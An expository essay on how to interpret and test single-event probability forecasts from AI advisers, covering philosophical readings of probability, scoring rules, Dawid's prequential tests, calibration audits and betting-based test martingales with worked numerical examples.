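# Testing one-off probability forecasts from AI advisers by their record and by betting

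## What it means to say a single event has a 70% chance

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a possible event. Weather services, insurers and bookmakers have long issued such forecasts, mostly about recurring events such as rainy days, deaths among forty-year-olds and horse races. People now also ask AI systems about events that will happen once or not at all, and the systems answer with percentages. Those answers are harder to check than a rain forecast, and the first difficulty is saying what the number means.

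Suppose a foreign ministry asks an AI adviser for three forecasts. The adviser gives a 70% chance that a new ceasefire will still hold in six months, a 90% chance that a nuclear reactor under construction will start up late, and a 20% chance that a neighboring country's governing party will lose its election. Each is a one-off probability, meaning the probability of a single event that can't be repeated under the same conditions. If the ceasefire collapses after four months, that alone does not show the forecast was wrong, because a 70% chance of holding leaves a 30% chance of collapse.

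The collapse alone cannot show that the forecast was wrong. It would have refuted a forecast of 100%, but a 70% forecast allows for failure three times in ten, and this may have been one of those times. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of forecast testing, raise the same puzzle by asking whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was an error if it then rains.

We can normally check a probability by repeating the trial, but we can't repeat the ceasefire. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, used a marksman as an example in the article on which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Probability* is based. If the marksman hits the target with probability 4/10, the chance of at least one hit in four shots is 1 − (6/10)⁴, or about 87%. We could check this by having the marksman fire many rounds of four and counting how many include a hit, provided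 the marksman's skill stays the same.

### Frequency, propensity and belief

Philosophers have offered several accounts of what a probability is, and they part company over single events. On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion: the chance that a forty-year-old smoker dies this year is the share of forty-year-old smokers who do. This suits insurers and makes the number easy to check. But a coin that someone tosses exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 1 or 0, however fair the coin. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, discusses this as "the problem of the single case", and lists a presidential election and the American Civil War among events that seem unrepeatable in a strong sense. Richard von Mises, who built the frequency reading into a mathematical theory, accepted the consequence. Von Mises tied probability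 to infinite hypothetical sequences of trials and held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. By that standard the adviser's three answers have no meaning either. (Hájek points out that the standard is harsher than von Mises let on, since a million people are also a finite number.)

A less strict frequentist can put the ceasefire in a class of similar cases and use the proportion of those cases in which the event happened. But the probability depends on which class is chosen, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that a thousand people attended and only ten paid for. The crowd included ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he got in without paying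 is 99% if he is classed as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. An old piece of advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable data, but the narrowest class here, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred.

(Strictly, these figures give Alfred away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, so one payer belongs to both groups, and only Alfred does. With eleven payers the accident disappears and the problem remains.)

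The ceasefire presents the same problem as Alfred. It can be described as a ceasefire, a ceasefire in a civil war, a ceasefire brokered by a neighboring power, and perhaps the third attempt in two years. Each description picks out a different set of past cases. People also publish percentages for an AI catastrophe, which has no past cases to choose from.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Suppose two models forecast hospital readmission for thousands of patients, and for 500 of them the first puts the chance at 70% and the second at 40%. Those 500 patients form a reference class. If 340 of them (68%) return to hospital, the second model's forecasts were too low for that class, and its makers know where to correct it. The result doesn't reveal any one patient's probability, but it does show that the first model's forecasts were better for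 this group. The argument requires a steady supply of cases from one population, which a ministry's questions about ceasefires, reactors and elections do not provide.

On the propensity reading, an event can have a probability even if it occurs only once. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1983) imagines a long run of throws with a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, except that two or three of the throws use a fair die. Those throws belong to a sequence with a frequency of 1/4, and they are too few to change it, but the probability of a six on each of them is clearly 1/6. Popper concludes that the probability comes from the conditions that produce the throw, not from the sequence it belongs to. He calls this probability a propensity, a tendency of the whole physical situation. For example, a penny tossed over soft mud has a lower chance of heads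 than the same penny tossed over a tennis court, because in mud it can come to rest on its edge.

The propensity view helps more with explaining what a one-off probability means than with testing it. Popper himself held that testing a propensity requires repeating the trial with the relevant conditions held constant. Propensity theorists also disagree about what the tendency is toward. Hájek's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts two versions. In Popper's earlier version, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three about one-sixth of the time in the long run. In Ronald Giere's, it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three this time. Only Giere's version applies directly to a single event such as a ceasefire, and it doesn't explain how propensities are connected to observed frequencies.

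On the belief reading, "70%" describes how strongly the forecaster expects the event. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote in the preface to *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", meaning that it does not exist outside people's heads. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reproduces the passage in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*. For de Finetti, a probability measures someone's uncertainty, whatever its source. The uncertainty can be about the future, a forgotten past, or even the 2,001st digit of pi, which is fixed and can be worked out by computer.

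De Finetti used bets to measure belief. Someone who gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting treats 70 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it lasts. The prices have to be consistent, because someone who prices the "lasts" ticket at 70 cents and the "collapses" ticket at 40 will pay $1.10 for a pair that returns exactly a dollar. But consistency is a weak requirement, since one adviser can say 70% and another 5% and both can be perfectly consistent. *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti, who observe that researchers in many fields therefore suspect the approach of meaning "anything goes".

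Popper also uses the dice to argue against this reading. A gambler who knows that a few throws use the fair die, but not which ones, should bet on a six at close to 1/4 every time. The gambler still thinks that the chance on those few throws is 1/6, so "probability" cannot just mean a reasonable betting rate given everything one knows. A follower of de Finetti can fairly reply that 1/6 is the rate the gambler would offer after learning that a throw used the fair die.

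### Does every event have a probability?

Kolmogorov and Popper both wanted probability to describe the world, but they disagreed about how much of the world has probabilities. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Kolmogorov denies that every uncertain event has a definite probability. He treats the claim that one exists under given conditions as a hypothesis that someone must verify or justify in each case. For example, he thinks it makes sense to ask how likely a marksman drawn at random from a given unit is to hit a given target at a given distance with a given rifle, but the question is meaningless if nobody knows anything about the firing conditions. Popper proposed that every experimental arrangement generates propensities, which we can "sometimes" test using frequencies. He called this a physical or perhaps metaphysical hypothesis and found support for it in quantum experiments.

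Kolmogorov also warned that a probability for a single statement expresses only an attitude, which lasts until the person learns the answer. For example, someone without records might guess that snow probably still covered the fields near Moscow on 23 March 1930, when in fact it had gone the day before. In Kolmogorov's view, the general rule behind the guess is objective: snow usually covers those fields for the first twenty or so days of March, and one early thaw does not overturn that rule. He rejected views like de Finetti's, which seemed to promise valid conclusions about the world from analysing opinions alone.

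Popper's claim is easy enough to accept for dice and electrons. For a ceasefire, it is hard to say what the "arrangement" is or what observation would count against a propensity of exactly 0.7, so Kolmogorov's caution looks like the better guide. The choice between them matters less than one might expect, because we can't compare the adviser's 70% with a true value on either view. Kolmogorov's view allows that no such value exists, and nobody can observe the one Popper proposes.

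The two do agree that observation can test a probability when it is close to zero or one. Popper notes that people read a probability close to zero as a prediction that the event will almost never happen. Kolmogorov lists the levels at which people ignore a probability in practice: 0.05 for preliminary experiments, 0.003 in much scientific work, and less than one in ten billion in statistical physics. A single forecast of 70% doesn't imply anything that strong, but several forecasts together can. If the adviser's numbers are right and the three events are unrelated, the chance that all three have the less likely outcome is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.006. Out of 100 unrelated events that each have a 70% chance, the probability that between 60 and 80 happen is about 98%, so a count of 45 would be strong evidence against the forecasts.

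### Scoring the record

A forecast is a number p between 0 and 1. When the question resolves, the outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The record is the list of forecasts the adviser issued, each with its outcome.

Calibration is agreement between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, explains the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 by saying that about 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should occur, and about 90 of 100 at 0.9. More generally, the forecasts for a given set of events should add up to the number that happen. The choice of set matters because a forecaster who gives 0.9 to an event that fails and 0.1 to one that occurs also gets the total right. The usual practice is to group forecasts of similar size. Philip Tetlock did something like this with ten-year predictions made between 1985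 and 2005. Foster and Vohra quote the result, which no single miss would have shown: optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came about 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came about 12% of the time.

Calibration is useful even if the world is deterministic and "real" chances do not exist. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, so carrying one has the lower expected loss whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level, the total loss calculated from them for this policy equals the total loss the person incurs.

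A forecaster can also easily be calibrated but useless. Foster and Vohra consider weather that strictly alternates between dry and wet days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated in the long run. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is slightly miscalibrated but far more informative. Crediting the second forecaster requires scoring each forecast separately.

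The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², averaged over the record. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both. In the alternating weather, the constant 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25 and the 10%/90% forecaster earns 0.01. The average Brier score splits into two parts. With n forecasts in all, n_p of them at level p, and a fraction r_p of those events happening,

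average Brier score = Σ (n_p/n)(r_p − p)² + Σ (n_p/n) r_p(1 − r_p).

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second depends on what Höltgen calls sharpness, and it is zero when the forecaster has sorted the events into groups where either every event happens or none does.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Suppose the adviser believes the ceasefire has a 70% chance. If it reports p, its expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which simplifies to 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², so any departure from 0.7 makes the score worse. The table also shows the logarithmic score and, for contrast, the absolute gap between forecast and outcome.

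| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The absolute gap between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because an adviser can improve its expected score by claiming certainty instead of reporting its actual belief. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty, so people who use it often bar forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. A proper score encourages an adviser to report its belief honestly, but doesn't ensure that the belief is sensible.

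A poor Brier score does not show that the forecasts were wrong. A forecaster who says 50% about every toss of a fair coin is exactly right each time and scores 0.25. Another who says 80% about events that happen 95% of the time is wrong each time, but has a better expected score of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.15², or 0.07, because the questions were easier. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true chance is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures the difficulty of the question and the second measures the forecaster's error. Nobody can separate the two for a one-off event, because nobody knows q.

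A tester can check the forecasts against what they imply. Suppose the reactor is late, the governing party survives and the ceasefire collapses. The adviser's Brier score is 0.49 for the ceasefire and 0.01 and 0.04 for the other two events, an average of 0.18. If its three probabilities were right, the expected average was 0.153. Three questions are too few to draw any conclusion from the difference, but the comparison doesn't require a true probability for any of the events, and it works even when they have nothing in common. Instead of asking whether 70% is the true chance that this ceasefire lasts, the tester asks whether the sequence of forecasts survives testing, which is a question that evidence can bear on. The tests can use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, a restriction known as the prequential principle. One of the most severe tests is to bet against the adviser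 at its own odds.

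## Judging forecasts only by the record: the prequential principle

The restriction comes from the statistician Philip Dawid, whose *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) proposed judging any statistical method by the forecasts it produces. The method forecasts one observation at a time, each after the previous one has arrived, and the statistician compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Dawid called this approach "prequential", which his *Prequential Analysis* explains as a blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

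The approach suits an AI adviser because the tester doesn't need to know how the system arrived at a forecast of, say, 70%. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid treats the forecaster as a black box and judges it by its performance, regardless of its underlying theory. The one firm requirement is "no peeping", which means that every forecast must be submitted before its outcome is known.

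### The weak principle and two ways to break it

*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) turned the idea into two exact principles. Under the weak prequential principle, a measure of agreement between forecasts and outcomes may depend only on the forecasts the forecaster actually issued and the outcomes that occurred, not on the strategy, if any, that produced the forecasts. The Brier score and the calibration checks already described satisfy this principle, but some natural-looking criteria do not.

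A test that compares outcomes with marginal probabilities can give different results for two advisers with identical records. The marginal probability of an event is the chance the adviser would have given it at the very beginning, before seeing any outcomes. Suppose an adviser forecasts a series of events that all happen, and gives them chances of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. It may have begun with no idea how common such events are and learned from each one, in which case every event has a marginal probability of 1/2. Or it may have settled on these numbers at the start and would have issued them whatever happened, in which case the marginal probabilities are the same as the forecasts. The average gap between outcomes and marginal probabilities is 1/2 for the adviser that learns, but shrinks toward zero for the one that does not.

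An ordinary significance level can go wrong in the same way. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the forecaster's model is right. In an example from Dawid and Vovk, a measured quantity comes out at 4 every time. One forecaster expects each value to be about half the previous one. Another expects about 2 every time and ignores the past. Both issue the same forecasts throughout, because half of 4 is 2 and the example gives them the same opening forecast. A tester then uses each forecaster's full model to calculate the probability that the latest value would be 4 or more. The probability is 0.00027 under the first model, which implies that the series usually stays near zero, and 0.023 under the second. The same forecasts and outcomes therefore give significance levels that differ by a factor of about 85.

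Both criteria need a full model, which gives a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. An AI adviser that answers questions as they come in never states one. To work out its marginal probability for the 40th question, a tester would need to know what it would have said after each of the roughly 550 billion possible combinations of the 39 earlier outcomes. The adviser may not even have a strategy that determines those answers. Dawid and Vovk give the example of a weather forecaster who just produces a chance of rain each day.

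The strong prequential principle is for testers who still want a significance level. A test obeys it if its test statistic has the same distribution whatever model the forecaster uses, provided the outcomes follow that model. The distribution need only be approximately the same, and only in long records. The tester can then calculate how surprising the record is without knowing the model. Many useful tests meet this condition.

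### Why unlike events can go into one test

The reason lies in the errors. Let the error on question i be yᵢ − pᵢ, the outcome minus the forecast. If pᵢ is the right probability given everything known when the adviser issued it, the error is 1 − pᵢ with probability pᵢ and −pᵢ with probability 1 − pᵢ. Its expected value is

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ = 0.

This is true whatever happened on earlier questions, so the errors are uncorrelated even when the events are closely linked. For example, the collapse of a ceasefire might make a reactor delay much more likely. But if the adviser has seen the collapse before it forecasts the delay, a correct forecast already allows for it. (If the adviser issues both forecasts on the same day, this argument no longer works.)

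The variances of uncorrelated errors add up. Each error has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is never more than 1/4, so the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). That is 0.05 for 100 forecasts and 0.01 for 2,500. A running total whose expected change is always zero, given the past, is called a martingale. The martingale law of large numbers states that, if the forecasts are right, the average error tends to zero with probability one:

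(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) → 0.

This argument doesn't require repeated trials or independent events. Dawid (2014) notes in *On Individual Risk* that the events don't even have to be of the same type. We can add the error on a ceasefire forecast to the error on an election forecast because each has an expected value of zero under the adviser's own probabilities.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Failing a calibration test therefore contradicts something the forecaster was committed to. Dawid stressed that the theorem is also awkward, because real forecasters are often badly calibrated and know it, but a perfectly consistent one has to rule out that possibility in advance, however strong the evidence of it becomes.

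### Calibration on parts of the record

Calibration over the whole record is a weak requirement. If rainy and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 50% meets it. But a tester who looks only at every second day will find that it rained on all of those days or on none, although the forecast for each was 50%.

Dawid's theorem covers any such selection, as long as the tester chooses each question before its outcome is known. The choice can depend on earlier outcomes and on the forecast itself. *On Individual Risk* gives the example of Tuesdays that follow two rainy days. For an AI adviser, a tester might select questions about armed conflict, forecasts above 90%, or forecasts issued just after two misses. If the forecasts are right, the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency should shrink toward zero on every selection that keeps growing. The test would be worthless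 if testers could choose questions after learning the outcomes, because they could pick only events that didn't happen and report a frequency of zero.

The tester should also write down the selection rules before the questions resolve. A tester who tries 20 rules, each with a 5% chance of failing a good forecaster, should expect about one failure even if every forecast was right.

### The normal-approximation test

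A record of 50 forecasts won't settle down to its long-run average, so a tester needs to know how large a gap is too large. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid published a test for this in 1993. It divides the total error by its standard deviation:

z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

If the forecasts are right, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so it falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. This is true for almost any model the forecaster might have used, so the test satisfies the strong principle.

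Suppose an adviser issues 50 forecasts of 80%, and 34 of the events happen. The expected number is 40 and the variance is 50 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8, so z is −6/√8, or about −2.1. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a shortfall at least this large is about 1.7%. We can check the approximation in this case. If the right probability is 80% every time, whatever has happened before, the outcomes are independent, and an exact binomial calculation gives 3.1%. The record is evidence that the adviser was overconfident, but weaker evidence than the normal approximation implies.

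A second adviser also issues 50 forecasts of 80%, 25 about conflicts and 25 about the economy, and 39 of the predicted events happen. The table shows why the tester should look at the two topics separately.

| Record | Forecasts of 80% | Expected to happen | Happened | Variance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 50 | 40 | 34 | 8 | −2.1 |
| Second adviser, all questions | 50 | 40 | 39 | 8 | −0.4 |
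| Second adviser, conflicts | 25 | 20 | 15 | 4 | −2.5 |
| Second adviser, economy | 25 | 20 | 24 | 4 | +2.0 |

The second adviser's overall total looks excellent only because two large errors cancel out. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid allow a tester to combine groups with no questions in common by adding the squares of their z values and comparing the sum with a chi-squared distribution. Here the sum is 6.25 + 4 = 10.25. If the forecasts are right, the probability of a sum at least that large from two groups is about 0.6%. So the second adviser's record is worse than the first's, provided the tester planned to split the questions by topic.

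The test doesn't require the events to be alike or independent, but it has three other requirements. The adviser must have the outcomes of the earlier questions when it issues each forecast. The record must include every forecast in the chosen group. The total variance must be large enough for the normal approximation to work, and forecasts near 0 or 1 add little to it. A forecast of 80% adds 0.16 and a forecast of 99% adds 0.0099, so it takes about 808 forecasts of 99% to match the variance of the 50 forecasts of 80% in the example.

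The tester also has to decide in advance when to stop. In Dawid and Vovk's version, the tester sets a threshold for the total variance and calculates z once the total passes it. With a threshold of 7.9, the first adviser's test would end at the 50th forecast. Someone who checks z after every outcome and stops at the first bad value will reject good forecasters far too often. A test based on the capital of someone who bets against the forecasts avoids this problem. In a later paper, also titled *Prequential probability*, Vovk (2009) showed that for yes-or-no events the betting approach and the ordinary probability approach are equivalent ways of justifying such tests.

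### What a good record says about a single forecast

A good record provides almost no direct check on any one forecast in it. Suppose that exactly 40 of an adviser's 50 events happen, and that one of the forecasts was about the ceasefire. If the adviser had given the ceasefire 30% instead of 80%, the expected total would have been 39.5 and z would have moved from 0 to about 0.2, so the record would still look fine.

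Comparing forecasters provides an indirect check. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that two sets of forecasts for the same events must come to agree if both are calibrated on enough selections. Suppose two advisers pass every calibration test that a computer could carry out, yet on infinitely many questions the first's forecast is more than 0.1 above the second's. The tester can select exactly those questions, because both forecasts are made before the outcome is known. On that selection, the first adviser's average forecast is more than 0.1 above the second's. Both averages can't approach the same observed frequency, as calibration requires, so disagreements this large must eventually stop.

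This result is surprising because it doesn't assume that the events have true probabilities. Dawid suggested in 1985 that the agreed values could count as the correct objective forecasts for that sequence of events. However, they are correct only relative to the information the forecasters used. For example, a ministry's staff might read newspapers while the adviser also sees satellite images, and both might make the best possible use of what they have. When the staff give 40%, the adviser might give anything from 10% to 80%, but its forecasts on those occasions will average 40% in the long run. Both sets of forecasts can be valid for the information they are based on. A tester who sees both can still show that the staff's are less accurate by selecting the questions on which the two differ.

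The result also holds only in the limit. *On Individual Risk* points out that a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts without affecting the conclusion, so the result doesn't determine the probability of any one event. It also doesn't provide a method for finding the agreed values. In 2014, Dawid claimed only that if someone's forecasts have passed a good range of tests, others can have "some limited confidence" in that person's next one. That seems about right for a ministry with a few dozen resolved questions.

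### Tests on a population

Computer scientists have obtained results for finite amounts of data by adding an assumption, namely that the cases come at random from one population. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board might receive a patient's file with the real outcome, or with an outcome that a computer generated using the program's probability for that patient. The program is outcome indistinguishable if the board can't tell which kind of file it has. More exactly, for every test A in a chosen set,

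|Pr(A outputs 1 on a real file) − Pr(A outputs 1 on a simulated file)| ≤ ε.

Suppose 20% of patients are over 80, and the program gives them a 60% chance of survival on average when only 30% survive. A test that outputs 1 only for survivors over 80 will output 1 on 6% of real files and 12% of simulated ones. The gap is 0.06, so the program fails if ε is 0.05.

Dwork and colleagues define four versions that give the board increasing access. In the first, the board sees only patients and outcomes. In the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient. In the third, it can ask the program about other patients of its choosing, and in the fourth, it can read the code. The second version is closely related to calibration on many subgroups at once. In the third and fourth, which are the most demanding, the board uses more than the record, which the weak prequential principle does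 not allow.

A program can pass without finding anyone's individual probability. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can distinguish the two groups. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival will then pass.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn the earlier comparison of two readmission models into a procedure that must end in near-agreement. Say that the models differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. Sometimes the first model is higher and sometimes the second, so one of these two groups contains at least α/2 of the population. The models' average predictions for that group are more than ε apart, which means the observed frequency is at least ε/2 away from one of them. Shifting that model's predictions for the group to match the observed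 frequency improves its Brier score by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The procedure then repeats with the corrected model. If the models differ by more than 0.2 for at least 10% of people, each round lowers one model's Brier score by at least 0.0005. Two models that both start with a Brier score of 0.2 can go through at most 800 rounds, because neither score can fall below zero. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues in which the two models also agree on the best action for each person.

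Roth and colleagues say that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. Even if the final models agree for 99% of the population, someone called Kasey may be in the other 1% and can reasonably complain. They answer that such cases are rare enough to send to a panel of experts, or to resolve by giving Kasey the more favorable of the two predictions.

A ministry with two advisers can use part of this. Suppose one adviser gave 70% and the other 40% on each of 40 questions, and 25 of the events happened. The first adviser expected 28 events (z ≈ −1.0) and the second expected 16 (z ≈ +2.9), so the record counts heavily against the second on those questions. This comparison doesn't require the questions to come from one population, because the ministry could identify each disagreement before the outcome. But since the ministry's questions don't come from one population, correcting the second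 adviser's forecasts may not improve the next one.

### What the adviser would have said

A natural objection to the weak principle is that it excludes useful information. Suppose two advisers have identical records of 50 forecasts at 80%, but one follows events closely and would have lowered its forecasts if conditions had worsened, while the other would have said 80% regardless. A government would want to know about this difference before relying on either adviser in a crisis, but under the principle the tester cannot take it into account.

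Dawid justifies the restriction in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* by arguing that an assessment should stay "close to the data". It should consider only the forecasts and outcomes that occurred, not where the forecasts came from or what might have happened in other circumstances. If the ceasefire collapsed, nobody can check what the adviser would have forecast had it held, because there are no outcomes to compare those forecasts with. Counting hypothetical forecasts can also produce very different verdicts on two forecasters who said the same things about the same outcomes, as happened with the series that always came out at 4.

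The defense is strongest for human forecasters, because we mostly can't know what they would have forecast had events gone differently. But a tester can often run an AI system again on an invented history and see what it forecasts. Dwork and colleagues found that, under plausible assumptions about computation, a predictor that passes is much harder to build if auditors can query it freely. They take this as a scientific argument for giving auditors that access as well as a list of past predictions.

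Dawid's principle is a good rule for deciding whether the issued forecasts matched events. It is too narrow for deciding whether to trust the adviser in new conditions, because the adviser's answers to other questions are relevant to that decision. A forecaster with no relevant knowledge can also pass a wide class of tests that obey the principle, a problem that Dawid's reason for it does not address. Some of the proposed remedies rely on forecasts that the forecaster never issued, which the principle excludes.

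## Betting against the forecaster: test martingales

If the adviser's probabilities are right, a tester who bets against the adviser at odds set by those probabilities should not expect to get rich. The tester can look at the result after every outcome and stop at any time, which the z test does not allow. Like the z test, the betting test uses only the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed.

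### The game

Forecaster, in this case the adviser, plays against Skeptic, the tester. Skeptic starts with one unit of capital, which can be play money. Each round has four steps:

1. Forecaster announces a probability p for the next event.
2. Skeptic chooses a stake s.
3. The outcome y, either 1 or 0, arrives.
4. Skeptic's capital K changes by s(y − p).

The stake s is the number of tickets Skeptic buys, and a negative s means Skeptic sells tickets. Each ticket costs p and pays one unit if the event happens. Suppose the adviser gives the ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting, and Skeptic starts with 1 unit and sells one ticket for 0.70. If the ceasefire collapses, Skeptic has 1.70. If it lasts, Skeptic pays out 1 and has 0.70 left.

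Skeptic must never risk going into debt, so K + s(1 − p) and K − sp must both be at least zero. The stake s therefore has to lie between −K/(1 − p) and K/p. Without this rule, Skeptic could double the stake after every loss until a win came, and would nearly always show a profit even against good forecasts. Casino players call this strategy "martingaling". Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that it often works in the short or medium term, which leads novices to think they can beat the odds.

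Every stake that the rule allows corresponds to a probability q of Skeptic's own. Let

q = p + s·p(1 − p)/K.

The smallest allowed stake gives q = 0 and the largest gives q = 1. Solving for s and substituting it into the change in capital gives

- K + s(1 − p) = K × q/p if the event happens,
- K − sp = K × (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not.

So each outcome multiplies Skeptic's capital by the probability Skeptic gave to what happened, divided by the probability Forecaster gave to it. In the ceasefire example, selling one ticket corresponds to q = 0.49, since 0.49/0.7 is 0.7 and 0.51/0.3 is 1.7. Skeptic doesn't need to have had 49% in mind, because even a bet made on a whim implies some q.

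Neither player needs to plan ahead. Shafer (2020), in *Testing by betting*, imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast the rainfall or the temperature at 10 a.m. Skeptic starts with $1 and bets against each forecast, never risking more than that dollar and any winnings so far. Having $1,000 after a year or two would be convincing evidence against the forecaster. The same game works for an adviser that answers a question about a ceasefire one week and a reactor the next. The version described here assumes that each claim resolves before Skeptic makes the next bet, and claims pending at the same time need extra rules.

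If the forecasts are right, Skeptic's capital should not grow on average. The sequence of capital values is then a test martingale, which means a martingale that starts at 1 and never falls below zero. The factor by which a bet multiplies the money at risk is an e-value. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines this more generally as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. A single bet against the adviser meets the definition, because

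p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

### Five claims

Suppose the adviser makes five claims, one after another, and Skeptic thinks it is overconfident about all of them. The second and fourth events do not happen.

| Claim | Adviser's p | Skeptic's q | Outcome | Factor | Skeptic's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Happened | 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Failed | 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 | 1.46 |
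| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Happened | 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Failed | 0.20/0.05 = 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Happened | 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 | 4.58 |

Skeptic, like the adviser, thought that every event would probably happen. Skeptic lost three of the five bets but finished with about 4.6 times the starting capital. Most of the gain came from the fourth claim, where the adviser gave failure a 5% chance and Skeptic gave it 20%, so Skeptic was risking about 0.20 to win 3.75.

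### Ville's inequality

A lucky bettor can make money even against perfect forecasts. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved that if the forecasts are right, the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. The forecasts are right if each event has the probability Forecaster gave it, given everything known when Skeptic bets. The proof has four steps.

1. Skeptic's expected capital never changes. Whatever the stake, the expected gain on a round is p × s(1 − p) − (1 − p) × sp = 0. Skeptic starts with 1, so the expected capital after any number of rounds is 1.
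2. Now suppose that Skeptic stops betting as soon as the capital reaches c. Skeptic can always stake zero, so this is also a legal strategy, and its expected capital after n rounds is also 1.
3. If the capital reached c by round n, Skeptic still has at least c. If it didn't, Skeptic has at least zero. The expected capital is therefore at least c times the probability of reaching c by round n.
4. Since the expected capital is 1, that probability can't be more than 1/c. This is true for every n, so it is also true of the probability that the capital ever reaches c.

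If the forecasts are good, Skeptic therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20, and at most a 1% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100. Ville called this result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning everything the casino owns.

The proof assumes that the events have probabilities, which is doubtful for a ceasefire. But Ramdas and colleagues note that Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk reversed Ville's reasoning and used it to define probability within the betting game. By this definition, an event is improbable if some strategy that starts with one unit and never risks more would make Skeptic rich whenever the event happened. The definition requires only Forecaster's prices and no assumption about what produces the outcomes.

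### Looking after every outcome

The inequality covers every moment of the game at once, so the tester can check the capital as often as desired. An ordinary p-value does not protect against false alarms from repeated checks. If a tester applies the z test to a perfect forecaster at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two equally spaced checks and about 19% with ten. A tester who never stops checking is certain to reject the forecaster eventually.

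Statisticians have complained about this practice since the 1940s, and in 1954 Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Researchers still do it. Ramdas and colleagues cite a well-known study of "power posing" whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect after each batch of subjects. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant.

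With the betting test, a ministry can stop when the capital reaches 20, when the budget runs out or when it loses interest. It can also carry on after a promising start. *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer, 2024) sets three conditions. Skeptic may not add new capital after losing. A tester who runs several separate tests must report total final capital divided by total starting capital for all of them, not just the winners. A tester who keeps betting must report the final capital, which is 4.58 in the five-claim example, rather than the earlier peak of 5.00.

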